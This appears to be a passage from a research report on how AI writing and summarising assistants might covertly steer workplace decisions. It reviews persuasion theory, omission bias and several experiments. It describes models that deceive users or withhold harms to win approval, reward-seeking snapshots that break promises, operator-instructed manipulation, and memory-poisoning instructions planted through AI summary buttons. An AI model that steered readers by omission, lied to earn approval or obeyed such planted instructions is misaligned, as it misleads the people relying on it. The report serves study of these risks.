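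Suppose 30 of every 100 projects are good, and a committee approves a project if it thinks the project has at least a 50% chance of being good. Without further information, the committee rejects every project, because each has only a 30% chance of being good. A summariser reads each proposal, finds out whether the project is good, and sends the committee a favourable or an unfavourable summary. Its objective is to get as many projects approved as possible.

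Suppose the summariser sends favourable summaries for all 30 good projects and for 30 of the 70 bad ones, chosen at random. Half of the 60 projects with favourable summaries are good, so the committee approves all 60. The committee does this even if it knows the summariser's rule, because a favourable summary raises the chance that a project is good from 30% to 50%.

| What the summariser does | Projects approved | Correct decisions |
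|---|---|---|
| Sends no summaries | 0 | 70 |
| Reports faithfully | 30 | 100 |
| Also favours 30 bad projects, and the committee knows | 60 | 70 |
| Favours every project, and the committee thinks it is faithful | 100 | 30 |

The important result is in the third row, where the committee makes no more correct decisions than it would with no summaries, so the information benefits only the summariser's objective.

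No rule can get more than 60 approvals from a committee that knows the rule and reasons correctly. Each approval requires at least a 50% chance that the project is good, so 30 good projects allow at most 60 approvals. If the committee raised its threshold to 75%, the maximum would be 40. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that their result is an upper limit for rational readers even if the sender can't commit to a rule.

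The optimal rule never gives a good project an unfavourable summary. The committee can therefore trust every unfavourable summary, which makes the favourable ones believable. Kamenica and Gentzkow compare this to a car salesman who frankly tells some customers that a car isn't for them. A committee that sees its assistant criticise many weak projects could reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the assistant is impartial.

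Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender commits to a rule, which fits software well because an operator can set the rule in the system prompt. They also assume that the receiver knows the rule, which is unlikely when the system prompt is hidden. If the committee wrongly believes that the summaries are faithful, the summariser can praise every project and get every one approved, as in the last row.

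A summariser that praises every project will soon be caught if the committee keeps count. If the committee knows that about 30% of projects are good, the chance of a faithful summariser writing ten favourable summaries in a row is about six in a million. A summariser that praised only 60% of projects would take longer to catch, though 12 favourable summaries out of 20 should look suspicious.

A committee is easier to steer when each member gets a separate summary than when all members get the same one. In one example, five members decide by majority. The assistant sends all five a favourable summary of each of the 30 good projects. For each of 50 bad projects, it sends a favourable summary to three members picked at random and an unfavourable one to the other two. Each member then gets about 60 favourable summaries. Half of them concern good projects, which is enough for her to vote yes on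 them all. The committee approves 80 projects instead of 60.

This works only if members vote on their own summaries without comparing them. It also leaves a trace, because the good projects pass unanimously while the bad ones pass by three votes to two. Working out which messages to send need not be hard. According to *Persuading Voters in District-based Elections* (2020), software can efficiently compute the best private messages for votes of this kind, whereas even approximating the best public message is intractable in general.

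### Steering by leaving things out

The summariser in the persuasion example sometimes gives a bad project a good report, and it can do this without writing anything false. Suppose everyone on the launch team knows three reasons to launch in March: a trade fair in April, advertising already booked, and a competitor's spring release. Four problems are each known to only one person. The engineer knows about the late deliveries, the warehouse manager about the stuck returns, the documentation lead about the untranslated manuals, and the support lead about the untrained staff.

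If all seven points matter equally, the team should delay, by four to three. But each person alone sees three reasons for March and one against. This is a hidden profile, the kind of problem that Córdova and colleagues used to test facilitators. Suppose the team solves it, and all seven points appear in the thread. The committee then reads a five-line summary that lists the three reasons for March and two of the four problems, so March now leads by three to two. Every line is true, and the summary looks balanced because it mentions problems as well as advantages.

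This could happen without anyone intending it. A summariser that keeps the points several people mention would include all three advantages, which everybody knows, and could drop all four problems, because each came from one person. Giving common views more space makes sense in a survey of opinions, but a fact can be just as important when only one person knows it.

Some evidence suggests that language models lose minority contributions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested summaries of 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. Summaries from every language model tested were worse at representing people who thought they held a minority view than at representing everyone else. This evidence is limited because the study covered only two questions and used opinions rather than facts about a project.

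*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) distinguishes inclusion bias, where a summary systematically omits certain groups, from hallucination bias, where it invents or misattributes statements. It also notes that language models don't give equal weight to all parts of a long text, so a summary may under-represent a speaker because of when she spoke.

Whether an omission steers the reader depends on what she infers from it. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) models an algorithm that shows a decision-maker a few true facts about a case. A naive reader accepts these facts and makes her best guess about the rest. A sophisticated reader also considers why the algorithm chose them. If she knows that the algorithm always mentions good news about suppliers when there is any, she will take silence about suppliers as a bad sign.

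Guo and Spiess assume that the algorithm's designer wants the same outcome as the reader. They note that a designer with other aims could deceive readers mainly by leaving out the most relevant facts. But readers don't always do better when shown everything. In the paper's simulation with data on about 1,500 homes, naive readers made better estimates from ten well-chosen features than from all 43. The simulated readers followed a formula, but committees also ask for summaries because a good selection can be more useful than the full material.

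### When people talk, learn or use different assistants

Colleagues also talk in corridors and on the phone, where no AI edits what they say. If these conversations account for half of all the influence in the launch team, and the other numbers stay the same, the eventual shift falls from 0.057 to 0.031. It falls by a little less than half because people talking directly also pass on opinions that the AI has already shifted.

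Outside conversations do more damage to the persuasion scheme. A favourable summary leaves the committee that approves 60 projects exactly at its threshold, so any small doubt from another source is enough to change its decision. If one member phones the engineer, the committee may reject the project. Kamenica and Gentzkow extend their theory to readers with outside information, and a careful summariser would have to allow for that information by being more accurate. For example, it could recommend only 50 projects, which would leave the committee 60% confident in each rather than 50%.

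In the example of the missing facts, one phone call would produce a three-to-three tie, and the committee would need a second call to reach the right answer. Committee members who know the team are the most likely to make these calls. People further from the work depend more on the summary and are less likely to know whom to ask.

People might also learn to discount what they read. A reader who knows that the assistant adds 0.03 to every message can subtract it, but knowing only the direction of the bias is not enough. Omissions are even harder to correct, because readers cannot subtract a standard amount to account for a fact they have never heard of.

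Experiments suggest that people are slow to draw conclusions from silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders chose whether to disclose information to receivers. The senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told, unless they got repeated feedback.

Committees get little feedback of that kind. They may wait months to learn how a launch went, and they never find out how a rejected project would have done. Scepticism can also go too far, because if the committee stopped believing favourable summaries altogether, it would go back to rejecting all 100 projects, including the 30 good ones.

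A firm could instead have people use different assistants. In the network model, this helps if the biases point in different directions. If half the team's messages go through an assistant with ν at 0.8 and the other half through one with ν at 0.2, the effects on a team at 0.5 cancel out. If the second assistant's ν is instead 0.7, the eventual shift falls only from 0.057 to 0.047.

Tsirtsis and colleagues found largely similar biases across language models from different families, possibly because the developers trained them on much the same internet text. Mixing vendors should therefore work less well against these biases than against a slant that comes from one operator's instructions, such as the bias in X's "Explain this post" feature, which the researchers traced to a single guideline. Mixing vendors would not help with the launch summary if both assistants kept only the points that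 several people had mentioned, because both would leave out the same four problems.

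## Studies of assistants that pursue an objective

The mathematical example of the biased summariser assumed that its objective was to get as many projects approved as possible. In a real office assistant, an operator could write an objective into the system prompt, a developer could train the model on users' approval, or a firm could tune the assistant to a business measure such as faster agreement or fewer escalations to management. Many experiments show that models follow instructions to promote something. Training on approval has produced manipulative models in simulations, but the danger from business measures is still mostly theoretical.

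### An operator's instruction

Much of the evidence comes from advertising. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test in which the operator nudged 23 leading models towards a sponsored flight at about twice the price, and most of them recommended it. The paper's own experiments closely reproduced one of that test's main results, and also found that users could avoid being steered by asking for a table of the options. Asking for a table would help a launch committee less, because the same assistant would choose which facts to include.

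In conversation, a model's instructions seem to influence people more than its unintended leanings do. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models told to argue for one side with models that only gave information. The models told to argue persuaded people, but the default political lean of the others had no detectable effect.

One scenario in *Propensity Inference* (2026) is much closer to the launch team's situation. A model acted as a company's email assistant, with instructions to "actively support decisions that maximize business value" and to be wary of harming the company's interests. An employee wanted to send a colleague an ethics concern. In its written reasoning, the model noted that this was his right and that it was only an email assistant, but then considered whether its instructions meant that it should not simply do as he asked. This one example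 doesn't show how often models would interfere, but a manager could easily write such instructions without meaning to suppress anything.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, bars the assistant from steering the user "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", including by selective emphasis or omission (quoted in Finke and Casper, 2026, *Corporate Loyalty*). It isn't clear that the rule covers an operator's agenda. The rule also protects the user, while a rewriting tool mainly affects the people who read the user's message.

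Models sometimes resist the objective they are given. In *Same Dangerous Objective, Opposite Advice* (2026), a hidden instruction told a model to promote one of two equally priced device-protection plans and to invent drawbacks for the other. The model appears to have steered away from that plan instead, perhaps because the instruction was so plainly manipulative. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for conspiracy theories in conversations with people who were unsure about them. Several models raised belief in the theories, but GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused, and an instruction to give only accurate information greatly weakened the effect.

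These defences work against lies and blatant instructions. A system prompt that asks the assistant to "help teams align on the roadmap" would probably not trigger a refusal, and an assistant can favour March using only true statements.

### People who decided with such an assistant

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people imaginary decisions about purchases or personal conflicts. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI agent. One group had a neutral agent whose job was to help them. A second group had an agent with a hidden aim of moving them to a harmful option. A third had an agent with the same hidden aim and a set of established psychological tactics.

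In the purchase decisions, people whose agent had only the hidden aim switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases, compared with 28.3% with the neutral agent. (The abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%, but the effect size Sabour and colleagues report matches the figures given here.) In the personal decisions, the rates were 42.3% and 12.8%. The psychological tactics added almost nothing to these rates, so an operator would need no expertise to get the effect. In the purchase decisions, 86.8% of people found the manipulative agent helpful, and only 13.2% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, although nobody had asked them about one. The choices were hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by choosing badly.

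In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) used a task that looks more like office work. They asked 299 Democrats and Republicans to act as a mayor and divide a city's remaining funds between public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare. Each person proposed a split, got comments from GPT-3.5, discussed the split with the model and then chose a final one. The researchers had secretly made the model liberal, conservative or neutral.

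Democrats who talked to the conservative model cut education by 5.7 percentage points on average and gave veterans' services 5.5 more. Republicans who talked to the liberal model cut public safety by 6.6 points and gave education 5.0 more. These changes are about as large as the unexplained shifts in the charity experiment, but the cause is much clearer here because participants were randomly assigned to biased or neutral models. Recognising the bias did not reduce its effect, although people who spotted it may have differed from the rest in other ways. Nearly half of the participants asked the model for its opinion on the split, so they had partly invited the influence, unlike a committee that only reads a summary.

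In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 participants picked an e-book to receive from a large Kindle catalogue in which the researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the titles as sponsored. Of those using a search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those using a chatbot instructed to promote them. The researchers used five models from different developers, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and found no significant differences between them.

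For another group, the chatbot also had instructions to hide its intent. The share of people choosing a sponsored book fell to 40.7%, and the share who reported any bias fell from 22.3% to 14.6%. Concealment made the chatbot less persuasive, since a chatbot that must avoid suspicion can't push as hard, but it still had far more influence than the search engine.

Readers are easy to steer from one book to another, because they might be equally happy with several. Colleagues choosing a launch date are easy to steer only if they have no firm view.

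### Eight weeks of covert argument

The main evidence against a large effect comes from a preregistered field experiment on ordinary chatbot use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group got a custom chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups got an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

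Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force users into such a conversation.

This is good evidence against the idea that an everyday assistant will gradually persuade its users of its own view. It also weakens the assumption that small effects must add up over weeks of use. The gap between 1 and 21 points may be somewhat exaggerated, because the open conversation came at the end and part of its effect could have faded later.

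The result is only partly reassuring for the launch team. The covert chatbot could act only when people raised the policy, which many of them probably seldom did, whereas an assistant that rewrites the team's messages encounters the launch all the time. In the 2023 experiment with slanted suggestions, everyone had to write about the topic, and opinions moved about six times as far in one session. Velez and colleagues also measured only what the chatbot's own users believed, but a rewriting tool can affect a committee without changing the writer's mind.

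The large effects of open persuasion are also a poor guide to message editing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers, apparently because it could supply more information faster. Experts who had practised against the AI could match it once it had to write at human speed and length. A tool that rewrites a three-sentence email has no room to add that much information.

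Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasive power found in studies has not appeared in the real world. This is a fair challenge to predictions about elections, where many people are looking for AI persuasion. A softened objection in an internal email would attract far less attention, so the absence of known cases is weaker evidence that steering isn't happening in offices.

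People might also learn to distrust a biased assistant if they find out when it is wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants discuss five reasoning questions with a model that argued for a particular answer. Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation came to trust a model that had always been right 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the model that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that had always been right 38%. Five conversations are not many, but a committee without such feedback may not learn much from longer use either.

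### Training on users' approval

An assistant could also acquire an objective that nobody wrote down. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book tickets, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly if the model mentioned the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had worked, to carry on as if it had never tried to book, or to cast doubt on the trip by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

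In another task, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as start smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience at first and then rated the model more highly. The model learned to leave out the negative consequences, although the researchers had not told it to.

In simulated therapy conversations, the model also learned to encourage harmful behaviour only in the users who would reward it for doing so, even when they made up just 2% of users. It treated everyone else properly, so spot checks could easily have missed the problem. Adding safety examples to the training did little to fix the problem, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

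The users in these experiments were language models, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic. The results show that manipulation can arise from training on approval, but they don't measure how common it is in commercial assistants.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its output. Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a model that tries to score well and a model that does what its developers intend act identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

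To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy's documents said the reverse. Both copies were then given coding tasks that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

Højmark and colleagues applied this method to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. A late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of the grader's supposed preference therefore grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

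These snapshots are not the o3 that OpenAI released, and a coding task is very different from an email about a launch date. Nobody has shown that a writing assistant edits objections according to what it predicts a grader will reward. Still, the finding gives some reason to doubt that a model will stay honest because its developers want it to, at least where the scoring rewards something else.

### Tuning for quick agreement

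The evidence is thinnest for assistants that pursue business measures. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that when a developer profits from engagement and trains its assistant to increase it, users can't reliably tell whose interests a response serves. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) warns that people's preferences for validation and avoiding conflict may be at odds with fair discussion. Parisi and colleagues add that selecting facilitators by user preference can reward those that merely feel effective, and that facilitators could come to serve a meeting's organisers rather than its participants. None of this shows that an office assistant tuned for agreement would soften objections.

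An invented example, not a research finding, can illustrate how that could happen. Suppose a vendor counts a thread as successful if the team reaches a decision within a day, and retrains its rewriting tool every month on the messages from successful threads. At the start, the tool softens 30% of objections and leaves 70% firm. Teams reach a decision within a day in 80% of threads with a soft objection, but in only 40% of threads with a firm one, because a firm objection needs an answer.

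Of 100 objections, 24 soft ones and 28 firm ones end up in the training data, so 46% of the examples are soft. If the retrained tool copies this mix, it will soften 46% of objections the next month. The share then rises to 63%, 77% and 87% with each further round of training.

Nobody here plans to deceive anyone. The vendor wants teams to decide faster, and the tool reproduces the wording that was common in its examples, without needing any concept of the March launch. Supporters' messages already lead to quick agreement and don't need changing, so the tool's edits would favour whatever most of the team wanted. If most people opposed March, the same tool would soften the case for launching. A tool meant to reduce escalations could similarly soften complaints that would otherwise reach senior managers.

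The process could fail at several points. Soft objections might cause confusion and make threads longer. Writers might restore their own wording, although participants in the UK study left most AI paragraphs unedited. The vendor could also choose a better measure, such as counting a decision as successful only if the team hadn't reversed it three months later. Firm wording would then be less likely to score badly when the objection turned out to be right.

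### A facilitator that learned its own rules

Researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities developed a facilitator that learns a policy (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026, *Learning to GUIDE the Group*). They criticise earlier work for treating immediate agreement as the main measure of success. They also evaluated participants' comfort, the friction participants reported and their opinions of the facilitator.

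The researchers began with 432 people in groups of three. Each group discussed a policy, negotiated over real money and tried to agree on a charity, with a facilitator that followed human-written instructions. An AI system then drew lessons from the transcripts, ratings and outcomes and wrote them up as rules, starting from an empty rulebook. At selected moments in the conversations, an AI judge calibrated against 20 human annotators compared what the facilitator would do under the new rules and under the previous version. The judge's preferences determined which rules survived, so the facilitator learned to make interventions that the judge preferred. Agreement and participants' ratings influenced the facilitator only through the lessons.

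The final rulebook has 53 rules. Some keep the facilitator quiet during rapid exchanges. Others favour questions over numerical proposals that could anchor the group. Parisi and colleagues suspected this kind of anchoring when their facilitator restated people's charity splits.

Liu and colleagues then tested the new facilitator with another 462 people. It used 29% fewer words than the earlier ones, and participants reported less friction (1.42 against 1.60 on a five-point scale). Groups did not agree more often; unanimous charity choices fell from 88.2% to 83.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies, and the later participants started with lower expectations of AI facilitation, so the comparison is less reliable than one within a single experiment.

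In both studies, participants moved towards the policy proposals they discussed by 0.15 points on a scale from 1 to 5, although the facilitator had instructions to stay neutral. Neither study included groups without a facilitator, so the movement might have come from the discussion itself. The movement was the same size under the handwritten and the learned rules, so there is no sign that learning made the facilitator steer more.

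People can read the rulebook, and the facilitator cites rules for each decision, which makes some problems easy to find. For instance, Liu and colleagues report that the learned rules sometimes lead the facilitator to accept a rapid consensus that the judge would have questioned. A manager who disliked this could change the rule, whereas a habit learned through ordinary training would be spread across the model's internal numbers. But the underlying language model has its own biases, which the rulebook wouldn't reveal, and the rule it cites may not be what caused its decision.

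### Hidden aims, altered messages and group decisions

No published study appears to have combined a hidden objective, an AI that changes messages between people, and a real group decision, though some come close. *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) describes groups that unknowingly included AI teammates with a supportive or contrarian persona. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), AI participants shifted a group's consensus but did not act as mediators.

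| Study | Aim or leaning given to the AI | AI changes people's messages | Group task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabour and colleagues | Hidden harmful option | No | No |
| Fisher and colleagues | Hidden political leaning | No | No |
| Salvi and colleagues | Hidden sponsored products | No | No |
| *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* | Supportive or contrarian persona | No | Yes |
| *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* | None | No | Yes |
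| Lee and colleagues | Protecting the junior member | Yes | Yes |

Results from people who decided alone may not hold for teams. Colleagues may challenge a claim that would have persuaded each of them separately, but they may also all rely on the same altered message. An experiment could test this with the hiring task that Córdova and colleagues used. Every group member would get a rewriting tool, and in half the groups the tool would have a hidden instruction to get candidate B chosen. Researchers could then compare the groups' decisions, and compare what members typed with what their colleagues read.

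## Evidence from systems and workplaces in real use

Experiments can show what an assistant could do to a message or a decision. Finding out whether the assistants people already use have such effects requires audits of live products, usage records and reports from staff. Few of these exist, and the most precise one concerns a social network rather than an office.

### One instruction in X's system prompt

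X has a feature called "Explain this post", which uses the language model Grok to give readers background on somebody else's post. It serves the reader, as a thread summariser does in an office. X publishes Grok's instructions for this feature, so *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* could run them independently.

The study used 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life, each from a different account. Grok responds to a post with three one-sentence claims about it, so five runs per post produced 1,170 claims. Another model, GPT-5.4, sorted these into pro-choice, neutral and pro-life.

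When a post was pro-choice, 35% of Grok's claims supported it and 10% opposed it. When a post was pro-life, most of the claims supported it and only 4% opposed it. Tsirtsis and colleagues define the support bias as the difference between the two rates of support:

support bias = P(pro-life claim | pro-life post) − P(pro-choice claim | pro-choice post)

Grok backed pro-life posts an estimated 24 percentage points more often than pro-choice ones, with a 95% interval from 9 to 38 points. A matching measure of how often Grok contradicted posts also favoured the pro-life side, but by only 4 points.

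The posts could explain some of this, since the 39 pro-life posts may have made points that were easier to support. The researchers avoided this problem in the next step by using the same posts and leaving out, one at a time, the four guidelines X gives Grok on what makes a good answer. The third is to give "truthful and based insights" that challenge mainstream narratives ("based" is online slang for being unafraid of disapproval). This guideline accounted for 0.20 of the support bias, and without it neither bias was statistically significant. A bias of about 0.04 may remain, but 78 posts are too few to detect it reliably.

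The guideline doesn't mention abortion, and whoever wrote it may not have had abortion in mind. An employer could make the same mistake with an instruction such as "challenge excuses for delay". That instruction might tilt every summary of the launch thread towards March, and an administrator who searched the system prompt for mentions of the launch would find none.

The audit covers only one topic and uses posts from 2016. The researchers queried Grok through xAI's programming interface rather than the button on X, so the live feature may behave somewhat differently. They also measured only Grok's output, not whether the explanations changed readers' minds.

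### AI-written reviews at a scientific conference

Peer review is closer to an office decision, because the people who decide rely on written reports from others. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, received about 75,000 reviews for its 2026 meeting. Pangram, a commercial detector, classed 21% as AI-generated. Abdulhai and colleagues, who also ran the essay experiments, report that the conference prohibited AI-generated reviews and that senior scientists could see each reviewer's name.

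Abdulhai and colleagues selected about 9,000 papers that each had one review classed as entirely AI-written and one classed as entirely human. The AI-written reviews gave an average score of 4.43 and the human ones 4.13. The researchers call this "a full point higher" in their abstract, but the difference is 0.30, or about 7%. If a paper had four reviews and AI wrote one of them, its average would rise by less than 0.08. That could matter for a paper at the cut-off, though the researchers don't report whether it changed which papers the conference accepted.

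The human and AI-written reviews also stressed different things. Human reviewers were 32% more likely to praise a paper's clarity, 58% more likely to criticise it and 32% more likely to comment on the relevance of the research. The AI-written reviews were 136% more likely to discuss reproducibility (whether others could repeat the work) and 84% more likely to discuss scalability. These are relative differences. For example, about 17% of human reviews praised clarity, so probably 12% or 13% of the AI-written ones did.

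I would expect the change in criteria to matter more than the change in scores, because reports influence what a committee talks about.

If everyone who assesses a project uses the same assistant, the committee might read a lot about test documentation and little about whether customers want the product.

Detector errors probably don't explain the 21%. If Pangram wrongly flagged one human review in 100, those errors would account for at most 750 of the roughly 15,750 flagged reviews. Random errors would also make the two groups look more alike than they are. Errors related to style are more troublesome, because a person who writes methodical, checklist-like reviews might be more likely both to be flagged and to mention reproducibility. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that the tool could introduce correlations.

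A bigger problem is that reviewers chose whether to use AI. Comparing two reviews of the same paper rules out that AI users got better papers, but the reviewers themselves may still have differed. Those who used a chatbot despite the ban may have been busier, less expert or more lenient, and might have given higher scores without it. Some may have chosen the score themselves and used the model only to write the text. A conference would have to assign AI help at random to find out how much of the difference the AI caused.

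### What studies inside firms have measured

Research on workplace assistants has mostly measured how much people use them and how much time they save. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, classified about 175,000 requests that people typed into Copilot Chat during one week in February 2026. Almost a quarter were requests to edit text. The broader category of refining existing content grew from under 22% of requests to 28.5% between June and September 2025. It was more common in human resources and administration (31%) than in software jobs (17%).

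To protect privacy, software did the classifying, and the researchers could extract only anonymous totals. They could count requests to edit a message but could not read the message before or after the edit. The data also exclude the tools built into Outlook and other programs, where the engineer's rewrite would have taken place.

*AI and jobs* (2025), a research review, describes a Copilot trial with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. Copilot cut the time they spent on email by 31%. They may have written faster, or they may have read summaries instead of threads, which would make them more dependent on the summariser. The time saved doesn't show which happened.

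Satisfaction ratings are even less informative about steering. *Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2026) tracked how useful employees found Copilot, and administrative staff consistently rated it higher than scientific staff did. High ratings don't rule out steering, because the writers in the UK study liked AI paragraphs that misrepresented them.

AI summaries also affect messages from management. In *The Two Distinct Realities of AI Adoption*, from their podcast on corporate communications, Holtz and Hobson (2026) discuss a finding by Fresh that 28% of employees first see company news in an AI summary. The figure is secondhand, so it is only a rough indication. They also discuss how to write announcements that keep their meaning when summarised, so some senders are already adapting to AI summaries.

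None of these studies compares employees' drafts with the messages their colleagues received, so they can't show whether the assistants steered what the messages said.

### AI polishing and employee dissent

In August 2026, The News International's article *Study reveals AI can silence employees, not just help them* suggested that AI polishing could weaken dissent at work. The headline refers to one study, but the article draws on several. As the article describes them, none compares objections with and without AI polishing.

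Two of the studies surveyed employees about "AI awareness", which in such research usually means how far people expect AI to affect their own jobs. Among 203 service employees, those with higher awareness made fewer suggestions and gave fewer safety warnings. Among 319 hotel employees in China, those with higher awareness spoke up more if they had their managers' support and were eager to learn. Another study found that employees were more willing to raise analytical concerns with an algorithmic manager than with a human one. These results concern how people feel about AI or whom they report to, so they provide little evidence of what a rewriting tool does to an objection.

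The article's argument is still reasonable. It points out that fear of the consequences, rather than a lack of fluency, keeps employees quiet, and that better wording doesn't remove that fear. It also cites research in which heavy AI assistance made readers doubt a writer's sincerity. Researchers could test the claim directly by collecting real objections, having an assistant polish a random half, and asking managers what each writer wanted and how seriously they took the objection.

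Some workers soften their messages on purpose and are pleased with the results. In Axios' *Women have always self-edited. Now they're using ChatGPT to do it* (2025), the consultant Jennifer Borchardt describes using chatbots to sound more "conciliatory" but also more confident. She says she now gets faster, more positive and more constructive replies. People may be taking her points better, but when a message contains an objection, a quick and friendly reply could also mean that the reader didn't notice the objection.

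People also soften what they say without a rewriting tool. Tamme and Levin (2026), in *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns*, studied a consulting firm where employees filled in a short survey and then discussed the same themes with an AI voice interviewer. Depending on what counted as a favourable rating, in 20% to 41% of 44 first sessions an employee rated a theme favourably but later voiced a substantive concern about it. Even in the interviews, employees toned down their concerns and avoided assigning blame.

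The interviews therefore revealed problems that the ratings alone would not have. The study covers a single firm and doesn't compare the AI with a human interviewer, so it can't show whether employees would have been franker with a person. It does suggest that an employee's own draft doesn't fully record what she thinks. Comparing the engineer's draft with the rewritten email would show what the assistant removed, but not what she had already held back.

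A larger trial may provide better evidence. In *AI-Mediated Employee Voice and Performance* (2026), the same researchers propose randomly assigning about 2,000 consultants at a global firm to one of three conditions: no structured way to raise ideas and concerns, a survey with a human coach, or a weekly conversation with an AI agent. The study would track their performance for three to six months. Tamme and Levin suspect that AI could collect suggestions more efficiently but leave people feeling less heard.

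They plan to count suggestions and to separate new ideas from warnings about harmful practices, which could show whether consultants give fewer warnings to the AI than to the human coach. But they don't plan to compare what consultants tell the AI with what reaches their managers, so the trial could miss a warning that the AI softened.

Employees at Google have complained about that kind of softening. They used to post and vote on questions for monthly company meetings in a tool called Dory, and leaders usually answered the most popular ones. Fortune (2024) reports that in April 2024 Google replaced Dory with Ask, an AI system that combines and summarises questions. Anonymous employees told Business Insider that only softball questions now got through, which Google denied.

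Even a fair summary could have this effect. Suppose one employee asks why the company cut the support team in a record quarter, another asks whether more cuts are coming, and a third asks how it plans staffing. The summary "How is leadership approaching staffing?" covers all three but lets the speaker avoid the first. Staff knew that AI was combining their questions, so the dispute is only about whether it favoured the leaders. Settling this would require comparing the original questions with the summaries over many meetings.

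### Recommendations planted by outside companies

An assistant can also acquire a bias from a company that neither built nor configured it. Microsoft (2026) describes websites with buttons for summarising a page with AI. Clicking one opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. The request also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. If the assistant stores that instruction in its memory, it could affect answers weeks later, when the user has forgotten the button.

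Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers found 50 different requests of this kind in links sent by email. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. All 31 were real businesses rather than criminal hackers, and one was a security vendor.

This is good evidence that companies try to bias workplace assistants, but it doesn't show that they succeed. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours reported earlier no longer worked. Its example of a finance chief who signs a contract worth millions because of a biased recommendation is hypothetical. Microsoft also sells security products, which gives it a commercial reason to publicise threats, although its count is specific.

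The launch team would be at risk when the engineer asks her assistant for a second supplier. If the assistant has stored an instruction to favour one company, she might put that company at the top of her list and sincerely defend the choice to her colleagues, who would have no reason to suspect an outside influence. Users of many assistants can inspect and delete what the software has saved, so a planted memory can leave visible evidence, unlike a slant in the model itself.

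### Why the lack of a confirmed case proves little

These studies and news reports include no confirmed case of an employer or vendor covertly steering staff through a writing assistant. The Google dispute comes closest, but employees knew about the tool and the company denied the alleged effect.

How much the lack of known cases should reassure us depends on how likely someone would have been to discover one. Suppose we initially put the chance that a certain firm steers its staff this way at 10%. Hearing nothing should lower that estimate to about 5% if steering would come to light half the time, but only to 9.8% if it would come to light one time in 50.

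A firm that keeps only sent messages probably has little chance of discovering the steering. An investigator would need the engineer's draft, the assistant's version and the system prompt in force that day to establish that the assistant softened her objection because of an instruction. Without these, her email looks like an ordinary message from someone who supports the launch.

Steering is more likely to be discovered when many people know about it. A large vendor that deliberately slanted its writing tool would have to involve engineers and managers, any of whom might talk to a journalist. A department head can add a line to a team's assistant without anyone's help. If the steering is unintended, there may be no one who knows about it to expose it. X had published its third guideline, but the guideline's effect on abortion posts became apparent only when researchers ran the prompt with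 and without it.

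## Tests of disclosure, and what the law requires people to be told

The obvious remedy for hidden steering is to tell people about it. A disclosure can reveal four things: that someone used AI, what the AI changed, what its instructions told it to aim for, and who wrote those instructions. Suppose the engineer's rewriting tool had an instruction to keep messages positive. The launch committee could have found any of these notes under her email:

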